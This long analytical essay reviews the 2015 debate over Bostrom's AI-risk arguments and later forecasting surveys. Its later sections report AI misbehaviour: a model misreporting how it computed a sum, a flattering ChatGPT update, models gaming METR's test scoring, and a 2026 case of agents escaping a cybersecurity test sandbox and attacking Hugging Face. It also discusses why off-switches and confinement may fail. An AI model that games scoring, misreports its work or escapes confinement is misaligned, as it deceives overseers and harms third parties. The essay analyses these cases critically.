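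Clark's forecast about the diet was excellent. The chatbots of the 2020s learned mainly from human writing, which gave them a breadth that earlier programs never had. It is less clear whether they think like people. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers examined a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One group of features inside the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had carried the one, an explanation it had learned from people, instead of describing the method it had used. Developers have also begun to train such models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and Clark's argument gives no reason to expect that to make them more human.

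### Metzinger: what people might do to machines

Bostrom wrote about the dangers machines might pose to people, but Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz who studies consciousness, worried about how people might treat machines. In *What If They Need To Suffer?*, Metzinger (2015) argued that human beings are intelligent because they suffer. They have fragile bodies, live in dangerous surroundings and know they will die, and their brains constantly work to avoid unpleasant surprises. He wondered whether a good AI would need the same pressures.

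Metzinger was "strictly against even risking this", but as a thought experiment he listed what a machine would need in order to suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own.
- It can have bad experiences, which it wants to end.
- Those experiences are "transparent", a technical term meaning that they seem undeniably real and the system can't step back from them.

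According to Metzinger, a machine that lacks any one of these four conditions can't suffer. Meeting all four might be enough for suffering, though he didn't claim that it is, so he thought people should give moral consideration to any machine that meets them.

This is useful advice for an engineer, because blocking one condition would be enough. A conscious robot might register damage to its arm without finding it awful. But there is no agreed test for consciousness or the other conditions.

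Metzinger was also much less careful about whether each of his four conditions is necessary for suffering than about whether they are sufficient. A newborn baby seems to suffer long before it can think about itself. Either a very simple self-model counts, in which case many machines might have one, or suffering doesn't require a self-model. An engineer who trusted a wrong condition could create suffering while feeling sure he had prevented it, and the software could easily be copied a million times.

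None of this contradicts Bostrom, who had his own worry about simulated people. But Metzinger ended by asking whether there can be real intelligence without "an existential concern", and that question bears on Bostrom's argument. If Bostrom was right about instrumental convergence, a machine with no fear of death could be just as dangerous.

Bostrom and Metzinger differ more in the policies they proposed than in their arguments. Bostrom asked for more research on control, while Metzinger, in *Why we should worry about computer suffering*, called for a ban on all AI research until people can be sure that conscious machines won't have hellish lives. Such a ban would also postpone the danger Bostrom described, but taken literally, it would stop much of the work that might show how to build a machine that can't suffer.

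### The answers people picked out

The answers fill a 541-page book, so many people probably read only a selection. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015) has excerpts from 32 of them, all by computer scientists and software engineers, with one economist as a co-author. Rob Bensinger, who compiled it, explained that MIRI was especially interested in computer professionals. This left out Dennett, Clark and Metzinger, as well as Bostrom, whose argument Bensinger had defended against Searle. In a footnote, Bensinger said that other disciplines were relevant too, and listed psychology, neuroscience, mathematics, physics, economics and sociology, but not philosophy.

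Bensinger included the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who disagreed with him and called fears of runaway AI "not even remotely well grounded". But three MIRI advisers and one MIRI researcher made up one in eight of the 32 people he chose, compared with about one in 46 contributors to the whole collection. He also chose passages on what AIs would want and how things might turn out, so his selection looks more like a debate about Bostrom's book than the full set of answers does.

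Some of these computer scientists examined the intelligence explosion more closely than the philosophers had. Peter Norvig of Google thought that I. J. Good had treated intelligence as a "monolithic superpower". Norvig had spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and was pretty sure that a human-like mind running a thousand times faster would have failed too. This is a good reply to Harris's example of a computer that thinks a million times faster than people, but it doesn't show that such a computer would be harmless, because causing a disaster is usually easier than making peace.

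Thomas Dietterich, another computer scientist, divided an intelligence explosion into four steps. A system must run experiments, discover simplifying structures, design new computing mechanisms, and give those mechanisms the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. He thought only the fourth step was dangerous, and that engineers could limit autonomy and resources as they do whenever they test a new device. This proposal is more practical than anything the philosophers offered. But Dietterich mainly discussed a devious machine that persuades people to give it more of both, and its owners might do that without persuasion if the machine makes them money.

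Newspapers chose quite different answers to print. According to Edge's press round-up, Spain's El Mundo printed answers by Bostrom, Dennett, the physicist Frank Wilczek and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Germany's Süddeutsche Zeitung ran nine, including Metzinger's but not Bostrom's. La Nación in Buenos Aires chose six and the Italian magazine Nova a dozen, none by the four philosophers. None of these selections included Clark, who had made the most accurate forecast about how later systems would learn.

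In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) complained that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) also quotes him as writing for Edge that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". This is almost the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom used to argue that AI could be disastrous. Pinker was right that an intelligent machine needn't have the goal of ruling anyone, but Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip maker is dangerous without that goal.

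Bloggers also differed in whom they featured. Gizmodo's *Edge Asks The Intellects* quoted only Bostrom's answer, in particular his appeal for research. It also described dangerous AI as "still decades away", although Bostrom had advised against such confidence about dates. Boing Boing's *Very big thinkers ponder* (2015) listed Dennett first and mentioned Bostrom only in a quotation from Brockman.

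One Spanish article presented Dennett as mocking the idea that robots will soon rule us and contrasted him with the astrophysicist John Mather, who expected real AI quite soon. This reduced Dennett's argument about which danger matters to a disagreement about timing. Deric Bownds's MindBlog represented him better by quoting both his joke and his warning about giving up control.

Contributors wrote much of the early coverage. Alison Gopnik, Sheizaf Rafaeli, Samuel Arbesman and Mario Livio all published pieces about the question within a month. That July, a reviewer who had not contributed wrote that a thinking computer is "possible and, therefore, inevitable", and named Freeman Dyson among the book's stars.

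## Bostrom's TED talk, March 2015

Bostrom left his examples out of his Edge answer, but two months later he brought them to the TED conference in Vancouver. Bostrom (2015), in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, had about sixteen minutes for most of the argument of *Superintelligence*. The full text is on Amara, a website for video subtitles. He didn't number his premises, but there are roughly eight:

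1. Fairly small changes to an ape's brain made possible everything that people have built. Bostrom argued for this from the short time that evolution had.
2. Machines may well match human intelligence this century. He supported this with a survey of experts and the recent success of machine learning.
3. Machines can go far beyond human intelligence. He argued for this from physics.
4. They would pass the human level quickly. He illustrated this with a train and a redrawn scale of intelligence.
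5. A superintelligence could then decide what happens to humanity. He illustrated this with chimpanzees, and claimed it only for "some scenarios".
6. High intelligence doesn't guarantee a worthwhile goal. He derived this from a definition of intelligence.
7. A very powerful machine with a badly stated goal would do terrible harm. He illustrated this with smiles, a mathematical problem and King Midas.
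8. People can't count on switching such a machine off or locking it up. He argued for this by comparing it with human hackers.

Bostrom concluded that a superintelligence has to share human values to be safe, and that people should work out how to do this before anyone builds one. The most alarming parts of his case are the speed of the change and the harm from a badly stated goal, but he illustrated both more than he argued for them.

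### Ten minutes and two seconds

Bostrom began by asking whether modern life is normal. If the Earth had formed a year ago, he said, the human species would be ten minutes old and the industrial era would have started two seconds ago. (Two seconds is about right, but ten minutes represents only some 86,000 years, and humans are at least twice as old.) He showed a graph of world economic output over the last 10,000 years and joked that he wouldn't want to sit on it.

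Bostrom described technology as the immediate cause of the spike in the graph, then looked for the cause of technology itself. He showed his audience Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned 200 symbols, and Edward Witten, a physicist known for his work on string theory. He said their brains are "basically the same thing", except that Witten's is a little larger and perhaps has a few tricks in its wiring. Only 250,000 generations separate them from their last common ancestor, and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve. Bostrom concluded that fairly minor changes must have led from broken-off branches to intercontinental missiles, and that further changes to whatever does the thinking could have equally large consequences.

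This is a good argument that a small change can matter enormously, although a human brain is about three times the size of a bonobo's. It doesn't show that engineers will find the change easily. A door key has only a few notches, but somebody who has never seen the key could spend years cutting one that fits.

Bostrom's clock also counts against giving the brain all the credit. People had roughly their present brains for most of the ten minutes but had industry for only the last two seconds, about a third of one percent of the time. Price's image of Mount Fuji had the same weakness. Bostrom needed only the modest claim that nobody could have built a missile without a human brain, which is surely true.

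### Machines that learn

Bostrom then explained what had changed in AI. Programmers used to enter knowledge by hand into "expert systems", which broke easily and gave back only what people had put in. By 2015, he said, most of the excitement was about programs that learn from raw data, as infants do. He mentioned systems that could learn to translate between any two languages or to play any game on an Atari console.

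DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, had first shown its Atari program in December 2013, and it published a fuller paper in *Nature* a month before the talk. The same method worked for different games, but the program learned each one separately, so a copy that had mastered one game was no use at the next. Bostrom acknowledged in the talk that AI was still "nowhere near" a human's ability to learn and plan across different subjects.

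### Where "2040 or 2050" came from

Bostrom cited a survey of "some of the world's leading A.I. experts" on when human-level AI might arrive. The median expert saw a 50% chance of it by 2040 or 2050, depending on the group surveyed. Bostrom added that it could come much later or sooner and that "nobody really knows".

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the survey in detail. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and fellow philosopher Vincent Müller wrote to 549 people and got 170 replies, a response rate of 31%. They asked about machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, assuming nothing seriously disrupts science.

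| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median year for a 90% chance | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
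| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

The last column shows average probabilities, not the share of respondents who expected a bad outcome. Each respondent divided 100% among five outcomes, and on average they gave 31% to the two bad ones, including 18% to an existential catastrophe. The most cited authors gave an existential catastrophe only 8%, a third of what people at the AGI conferences gave it.

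"Leading experts" was a generous description of the respondents. Only 29 of the replies came from the most cited authors, while 115 came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise or host. Some sceptics refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If other people stayed away for the same reason, the estimated dates are too early. Müller and Bostrom tried to check this by pressing 28 people who hadn't answered, but only three replied. They also left out of the averages anyone who answered "never", as about one person in six did when asked about a 90% chance.

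Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. The overall median in their survey, 2040, was about 27 years ahead. When asked which approaches might contribute most, more respondents chose cognitive science (48%) than artificial neural networks (40%), although neural networks were behind most of the later progress.

These are reasons to treat the dates as a record of opinion, which is how Müller and Bostrom described them. But these reasons don't show that Bostrom misled his audience, because the most cited authors gave 2050 and he had mentioned both dates.

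### What experts said later

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) is an August 2025 repost of the old survey, so the survey can look newer than it is. Several surveys are more recent, but they ask different questions.

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers saw a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The group's earlier surveys gave 2061 (in 2016), 2059 (in 2022) and 2047 (in 2023). The test in Bostrom's survey was easier, so the 2042 date is more aggressive than it looks.

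But the same researchers gave 2098 as the date for automating every occupation, 56 years after their date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply. Such machines should be able to do every job, so the gap means that the wording of the question matters a great deal. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Only 10% of the people invited replied, compared with 15% in the 2023 survey, according to AI Impacts. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because they publish less than they used to.

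The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

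In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the same panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but a loss of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, which is a far lower threshold than human extinction.

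Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that October, in which 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29% expected it to be bad. The sample is small, and the poll's definition of AGI requires only performance at the level of a well-trained human across a wide range of tasks.

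In 2026, experts' dates for the arrival of AGI ranged from "already" to 2050, partly because they meant different things by the term. Their recent record suggests leaning towards the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that nearly everybody had expected too little progress, superforecasters most of all, whereas the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. But 18 months is a short test, and a forecaster who is right about benchmarks can still be wrong about AGI.

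Forecast dates for advanced AI continued to move closer. In November, Shane Legg, a founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. The same month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

### Humanville Station

Bostrom next argued that human brains are far from the physical limits of intelligence. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Nerve signals travel at 100 metres a second at most, about three million times slower than light. A brain has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Bostrom compared this unused potential to the power of the atom, which lay dormant until 1945.

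Bostrom's comparison of speeds is a strong argument that the upper limit on machine intelligence is high. It isn't a reason to expect anyone to reach that limit soon, because transistors in 2015 were already much faster than neurons, and computers built from them still couldn't do tasks such as tidying a bedroom.

Bostrom then redrew the scale of intelligence. Most people, he said, imagine the village idiot at one end and Witten or Einstein far off at the other. In his version, AI starts at zero and takes many years to reach the level of a mouse, then many more to reach that of a chimpanzee. After yet more years it reaches the village idiot, and "a few moments later" it is beyond Witten. He compared AI to a train that doesn't stop at Humanville Station but is likely to "swoosh right by".

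The idea follows from the example of Kanzi. If an ape and a physicist have nearly the same brain, two human brains must be even more alike, so a machine that can match one should need little extra to match the other. But a short distance on the scale can take a lot of work to cover. A chess program first beat a rated player in a tournament in 1967. That player was not very good, and it took another 30 years for a computer to beat the world champion.

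The experts in Bostrom's survey didn't expect AI to speed past the human level either. Müller and Bostrom had asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years of reaching that level. The median answers were 10% and 75%, or 5% and 50% among the most cited authors. Bostrom gave his TED audience the survey's dates for human-level AI but not these estimates, which would have made the transition sound much slower than his image of a train did.

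AI's progress in mathematics has since matched his picture more closely than its progress in chess did. Early versions of ChatGPT made mistakes in school arithmetic. Inc. Russia reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem dating from 1859, that he had produced with Claude. Independent technical checks had succeeded by 27 November, although the institute that offers a million-dollar prize for a proof had not yet accepted it. If the proof holds, AI advanced from mistakes in school arithmetic to this result in about four years.

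But many laboratory experiments can't be sped up, a limit that also applied to Harris's fast computer. A machine may therefore surpass people in one field years before it does in another. Bostrom omits this possibility when he describes intelligence as a single track. The omission matters to his argument because a machine that excelled only at mathematics and was mediocre at everything else would have trouble taking over the world.

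### Smiles and gold

Bostrom used chimpanzees to illustrate the link between intelligence and power. A chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man of the same weight, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends more on what humans do than on what chimpanzees do. Once superintelligence exists, humanity's fate may depend on the machine's preferences. He said that people have to stop imagining the machine as a person to think about those preferences, and that newspapers make this difficult by printing the same picture with every article about AI.

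Bostrom suggested thinking of intelligence as an "optimization process" that steers the future towards particular outcomes. On this definition, a superintelligence is very good at steering, but the definition doesn't specify which outcomes it steers towards. This is the orthogonality thesis, though he didn't call it that, and it doesn't imply that bad goals are likely.

In one of Bostrom's examples, somebody gives an AI the goal of making people smile. While the AI is weak, it does useful or amusing things. Once it is superintelligent, it finds it more effective to take control of the world and put electrodes into people's facial muscles, causing "constant, beaming grins". In the version in Bostrom's book, the AI uses electrodes to please a sponsor, and in the version in Andersen's essay on Bostrom, it uses heroin. In a second example, an AI has to solve a difficult mathematical problem,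 so it turns the planet into a giant computer and treats people as a threat because they might stop it.

Bostrom called these "cartoon examples". His general point was that anyone who builds a powerful machine to maximise an objective should make sure the objective includes everything they care about. He gave the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and lost his food and his daughter as a result.

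A cleverer machine could do worse with the same goal, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one in a million plans produces smiles by a horrible method, and that these plans produce more smiles than any decent one. A machine that compares a thousand plans has only a 0.1% chance of finding a horrible one, so its makers see jokes and good service. A machine that compares ten million will almost certainly find one, and will choose it because it gets the most smiles. The makers could test the weaker machine honestly and still not learn that the stronger one would do this.

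The advice to include "everything you care about" is too strong for most machines. It makes sense only for a machine powerful enough to affect everything else. A satnav's goal leaves out nearly everything its owner cares about, but this does no harm because a satnav can only suggest a route.

In Ovid's version of the myth, Midas begs the god for help and washes the golden touch off in a river. Bostrom left out this second chance, which is the part of the story most like ordinary engineering, where companies withdraw faulty products. A badly stated goal leads to permanent disaster only if people can't take it back, so the smile example depends on Bostrom's claim about the off switch.

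### Wouldn't it know what people meant?

A natural objection is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would surely know that nobody who asks it to make people smile wants it to use electrodes. Bostrom didn't discuss this objection in the talk.

The standard reply is that understanding an intention is different from being motivated by it. People who know that sexual desire evolved because it led their ancestors to have children still use contraception. The smile machine could likewise understand exactly what its makers meant and use that knowledge only to predict when they would try to stop it.

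This reply refutes the claim that understanding is enough, but it doesn't show that engineers will fail if they try to build a machine that acts on what they mean. Evolution has no purposes, so it wasn't trying to make anyone care about them, whereas engineers can test a machine, find that it doesn't do what they meant, and retrain it.

Bostrom's own solution relies on the machine's understanding. He thought it "beyond hopeless" to write out everything people value as computer code. Instead, he wanted an AI that uses its intelligence to learn what people value and is motivated to pursue those values or to do what it predicts people would approve of. He was "fairly optimistic" that somebody could solve this problem. So the objector is right that the machine's understanding is part of the answer, but disagrees with Bostrom about how hard it is to give the machine the right motivation.

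In Bostrom's smile example, the makers fix the goal while the machine is too weak to understand it. By the time it does understand, it has a reason to protect the goal it already has. Developers of modern chatbots work in nearly the opposite order, because the system learns what people usually mean from human writing before they train it to be helpful. This makes Bostrom's literal-minded machine less likely than it seemed in 2015. But developers still need to score the system's behaviour during training, and a system can learn to get a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

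There are real cases of this. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that was absurdly flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably part of the cause. This is a mild version of the smile example, since rewarding users' approval led to flattery. It was also easy to fix, and OpenAI restored the old version within days.

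Two months later METR reported that some of the newest models had raised their scores on its tests by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. When METR's researchers asked one OpenAI model whether the user had wanted this, it answered no. A model's later answer is imperfect evidence of what produced its behaviour. Even so, this is close to a direct test of the objection, and the model cheated even though it could identify what the user intended.

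The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the two groups found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to outwit it. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) used the attack to explain that AI programs follow goals set by humans but may make dangerous or illegal decisions along the way.

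These cases support Bostrom's claim that a system can understand people well and still pursue something other than what they meant. They support the rest of the smile example much less, because people discovered what had happened each time and none of the systems came close to controlling the world. The cases also come from settings where the system had an explicit score to maximize, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

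### Off switches and locked rooms

Bostrom expected his audience to object that they would just shut the machine off. He had already argued that a superintelligence would anticipate this. Here he added that people may depend on the machine by then, and asked where the off switch to the internet is. He also asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals never switched off humanity, although they "certainly had reasons".

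Bostrom's comparison with chimpanzees has the same weakness as Price's comparison with gorillas, because chimpanzees didn't build humans. It is still a good reason to doubt that anyone who lost control of a more intelligent opponent could regain it.

Bostrom was also sceptical about confining a superintelligence in a secure software environment, because human hackers constantly find flaws in secure systems and people can be talked into giving access to someone who shouldn't have it. He concluded that nobody should be confident of keeping such a machine locked up forever, which seems right. His next claim, "Sooner or later, it will out", is much stronger. If each escape attempt had a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success, but that assumes the machine's keepers let it go on trying. Confinement that lasts only two years would also be useful if researchers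 learn something in that time.

The attack on Hugging Face makes Bostrom's doubt more convincing than it was in 2015, because the agents that got out were far less capable than a superintelligence.

Bostrom didn't trust off switches or confinement to control a superintelligent machine, so he wanted one that would still be safe after it escaped. Its values would have to match human values in unforeseen situations as well as in familiar ones, where people can check its behaviour. He described making superintelligence safe as a further challenge on top of the very hard one of building it, and worried that somebody would build it without solving the safety problem. He admitted that part of the safety problem might have to wait until engineers know the machine's design.

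The challenges of building superintelligent AI and making it safe overlap more than Bostrom suggested. A chatbot that misunderstands its users is a bad product, so companies have a commercial reason to work on at least part of the safety problem. That reason is weakest where customers can't tell whether the machine has done what they wanted, and these are the cases that worried him most.

### How the hedges disappeared

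TED put the talk online on 27 April 2015. An undated copy of its page shows 4,632,705 views. The count doesn't come from the first few months, because the page includes Bostrom's selection as one of Foreign Policy magazine's 2015 Global Thinkers. On the same page, TED credits his book with the "ominous idea" that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention man need ever make, but that sentence came from I. J. Good, who was hopeful about it.

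Bostrom told his audience that scientists "may" learn to awaken the power of AI this century and that an intelligence explosion "might" follow. But the talk's official description, reproduced in TheTVDB's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), describes him as predicting that AI "will overtake us". CSER's notice that day was closer to what he said, quoting the passage about the village idiot with one small error ("what is done" for "what is dumb").

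Coverage of the talk also left out the survey's uncertainty. Trend Hunter's *Nick Bostrom's Artificial Intelligence Talk on Humanity's Future* (2015) reported that Bostrom "estimates" that AI will match humans by 2040 or 2050. Those dates came from the surveyed experts, who gave them a 50% chance, but the article presented them as Bostrom's own forecast. A month later, in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Haas (2015) wrote on the Future of Life Institute's website that Bostrom expected superintelligence by 2040 or 2050. The experts had given those dates for machines that match people, and half of the most cited experts gave superintelligence at most a 50% chance of following within 30 years.

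## The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, November 2015

*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), published eight months after Bostrom's TED talk, was the fullest piece of journalism about AI risk in these years. In it, Khatchadourian told Bostrom's life story, summarised his book and asked AI researchers what they thought of it. (The New Yorker's website also uses the title *The Philosopher of Doomsday*.) Ross Andersen had interviewed only people with ties to Bostrom's institute, whereas Khatchadourian spoke to several people who thought Bostrom was wrong.

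### The general who overslept

Bostrom grew up in Helsingborg, on the southern coast of Sweden, and hated school. In 1989 he found an anthology of German philosophy in a library, read it in a forest clearing and decided that he had been wasting his life. In 1995 he wrote a poem about a brave general who oversleeps, gallops after his army, hears a jet pass overhead and realises that courage is no match for machines.

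A year later Bostrom joined an online group of transhumanists, who hoped that technology would abolish disease and even death. He soon helped to found an association for the movement. Khatchadourian noticed that he still wore an ankle band with the contact details of Alcor, an Arizona company that will keep his body in liquid nitrogen in case somebody can one day revive him. Khatchadourian also reports that Bostrom drinks his lunch, chews nicotine gum and has 14 lamps in his office.

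Bostrom's transhumanism matters to the argument because it shows that he didn't dislike technology. At a Royal Society conference in London, he told AI researchers that it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. Someone who hopes that superintelligence will end ageing has more to lose from a bad one than someone who expects only slightly better gadgets. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that he talked more about the risks because describing the pitfalls is more useful than planning the furniture for a palace a thousand years in advance.

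### Sinking ships

Khatchadourian waited until more than halfway through the profile to explain in any detail how a machine could go wrong. His best example was a real program called Eurisko, which taught itself a naval war game in 1981 by playing ten thousand matches. It settled on a fleet of thousands of small ships that couldn't move, most of them meant to draw fire, and easily beat the human players in a national tournament. The next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships.

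Unlike the paperclip machine, Eurisko was a real program, and it found a way to win that would be monstrous in a real navy. But its programmer, Douglas Lenat, weeded out its bad ideas and gave himself about 60% of the credit. Its ships existed only on paper, so Khatchadourian had to ask readers to imagine a superintelligent version with access to the internet.

Bostrom told Khatchadourian that even a machine that only answers yes or no might be unsafe, because it could pursue goals while working out the answer. Khatchadourian imagined asking one whether a DeLorean, the car from *Back to the Future*, could travel to 1955. In his scenario, the machine takes over a police computer and impounds a DeLorean to experiment on. The joke is good and illustrates a serious point, that answering a question may require acting in the world, but the scenario assumes the machine can get into a police computer.

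Khatchadourian complained that Bostrom often gives machines "nearly divine abilities", such as working out the nature of human society by inspecting their own code. That is a fair criticism. No safeguard can hold a machine that can do anything, so a reader who doubts that machines will have such abilities can also doubt that containment is hopeless.

Khatchadourian made a mistake with Bostrom's arithmetic. He described a future with trillions of digital minds and gave it a 1% chance. On those assumptions, he wrote, lowering the risk of losing that future by as little as 10^-20 would be worth as much as 10^20 present-day lives. With ten trillion minds, it would be worth a billionth of one life (10^13 × 10^-2 × 10^-20). To reach 10^20 lives, he would need about 10^42 minds. Bostrom's academic paper does assume populations larger than that, but readers of the profile couldn't know this and had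 to take on trust Khatchadourian's conclusion that Bostrom thinks his work could be more important than anything else.

### Frankenstein and Mars

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex", Isaac Asimov's term for the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers. Etzioni accepted that his field would have to face Bostrom's questions one day. Decades earlier he had written a short paper about them and concluded that the problem was too remote to think about productively. He told Khatchadourian that nobody responsible expected "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years, and that as a scientist he wanted to see evidence. Edward Feigenbaum, a retired Stanford professor, thought AI was "eons away".

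Khatchadourian also quoted an unnamed leading researcher who worried about AI as little as about overpopulation on Mars. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had made the same comparison in public that March. The reasoning is that nobody has landed on Mars, so nobody knows enough about life there to plan usefully for crowding. This argument has some merit. The machines in Bostrom's examples follow instructions literally and are a poor match for later chatbots, so some of the early thinking was preparation for the wrong kind of AI.

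But Mars would fill up slowly, and the colonists could keep track of their numbers. Stuart Russell, one of Bostrom's main supporters among AI researchers, told Khatchadourian that AI was also different because people were spending billions of dollars on the missing breakthroughs. Few people, if any, were trying to fill Mars in 2015.

Russell also told how Ernest Rutherford said in 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read this in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk in a bad mood and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

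The story is a good reason not to say "never", but it is only one case, and the practical fusion power that people forecast in the 1950s still doesn't exist. Szilard had his idea overnight, but the first working chain reaction took another nine years. Russell added that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that Bostrom's problems weren't real. As Sandberg's comparison shows, nobody has proved that demons aren't real either, so the case for worrying has to rest on the billions of dollars being spent and the progress they were funding.

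Khatchadourian gave an example of that progress. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, said in an interview that getting a machine to describe a picture would take at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a program that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the program only associated objects with words and didn't understand what it saw, an objection close to Searle's. He then admitted that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong.

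The ten years in Etzioni's forecast ended in 2025. By then AI systems could hold a conversation, write working software and solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. His forecast looks wrong unless "A.I." means a machine that matches people at everything.

### Researchers who were less sure

Khatchadourian wrote that the people who say AI is not a problem "tend to work in artificial intelligence", but he also reported concern within the field. In 2009 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the field's main professional association, organised a meeting at Asilomar in California to discuss AI's effects on society. Most participants were sceptical of an intelligence explosion. But David McAllester, who led the group on long-term questions, was uncomfortable claiming to be 99% certain of safety for fifty years. His position is a modest form of the precaution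 argument that requires only a 1% chance of disaster in half a century.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks was behind much of the recent progress, agreed with the sceptics that AI was a long way off. He told Bostrom at the Royal Society that he didn't expect it before 2070. But he doubted that people could control it, because less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He expected political systems to use it "to terrorize people". When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

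Etzioni and Hinton both thought AI was far away. Etzioni therefore didn't worry, while Hinton expected it to go badly but continued his research. In 2023, Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. By then he expected AI to surpass people within 5 to 20 years, though his view of whether people could control it had changed much less than his timeline.

Another researcher at the conference objected that people can't even control computer worms, so they will have to work with AI or for it. Bostrom said he was frustrated that people tend to think either that the problem is hopeless or that it will solve itself, since both views imply that nobody needs to make an effort now. This is a good reply to both groups, but it doesn't apply to Etzioni's view that an effort would be worthwhile later.

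### "Really about religion"

Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist who had attacked the "myth" of AI in a conversation on Edge, told Khatchadourian that it was a mistake even to call the disagreement over AI risk a debate. People think it is about technology, he said, "but it is really about religion". He thought believers were turning to metaphysics to cope with being human and dramatising their beliefs with an end of days.

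The profile contains plenty of material for Lanier's comparison with religion. Bostrom hoped to escape death, and when he talked about digital minds merging into a kind of soup, he said that many religions describe heaven as merging with something greater. But he was also less certain than prophets usually are. He said he wanted to avoid declaring with great confidence what the best civilisation would be a billion years from now. In his book he wrote that many of its points were "probably wrong", and in an endnote added that he didn't know which ones.

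Even if Lanier was right about Bostrom's motives, they wouldn't settle whether the argument is correct. A man may buy fire insurance out of a morbid fear of fire, and his house may still have bad wiring. Bostrom also had a reason to play the danger down, since he wanted superintelligence to arrive and make people immortal. Lanier's complaint is more useful as advice to check the argument without relying on its proponents' sincerity.

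Critics were still making this charge in 2023, when they said in a Washington Post article that Price quoted that claims about AI and extinction "sound closer to a religion than research".

### Caricature and biography

Khatchadourian observed that both sides of the argument had appeared "in caricature", in headlines about either doom or a reprieve. He blamed this on the argument taking place on blogs and in the popular press instead of in peer-reviewed journals. He was only partly right. Chalmers and Bostrom had both published in journals, but most people didn't read them.

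The New Yorker itself made the same mistake under the article's title, where it asked whether AI will bring "utopia or destruction". This leaves out nearly everything the researchers in the article were worried about, such as unemployment, privacy and weapons. In *From The New Yorker*, a notice for the Future of Life Institute's readers, Conn (2015) changed the phrase to "utopia or dystopia" and introduced Bostrom, a member of the institute's scientific advisory board, as a leading advocate of AI safety.

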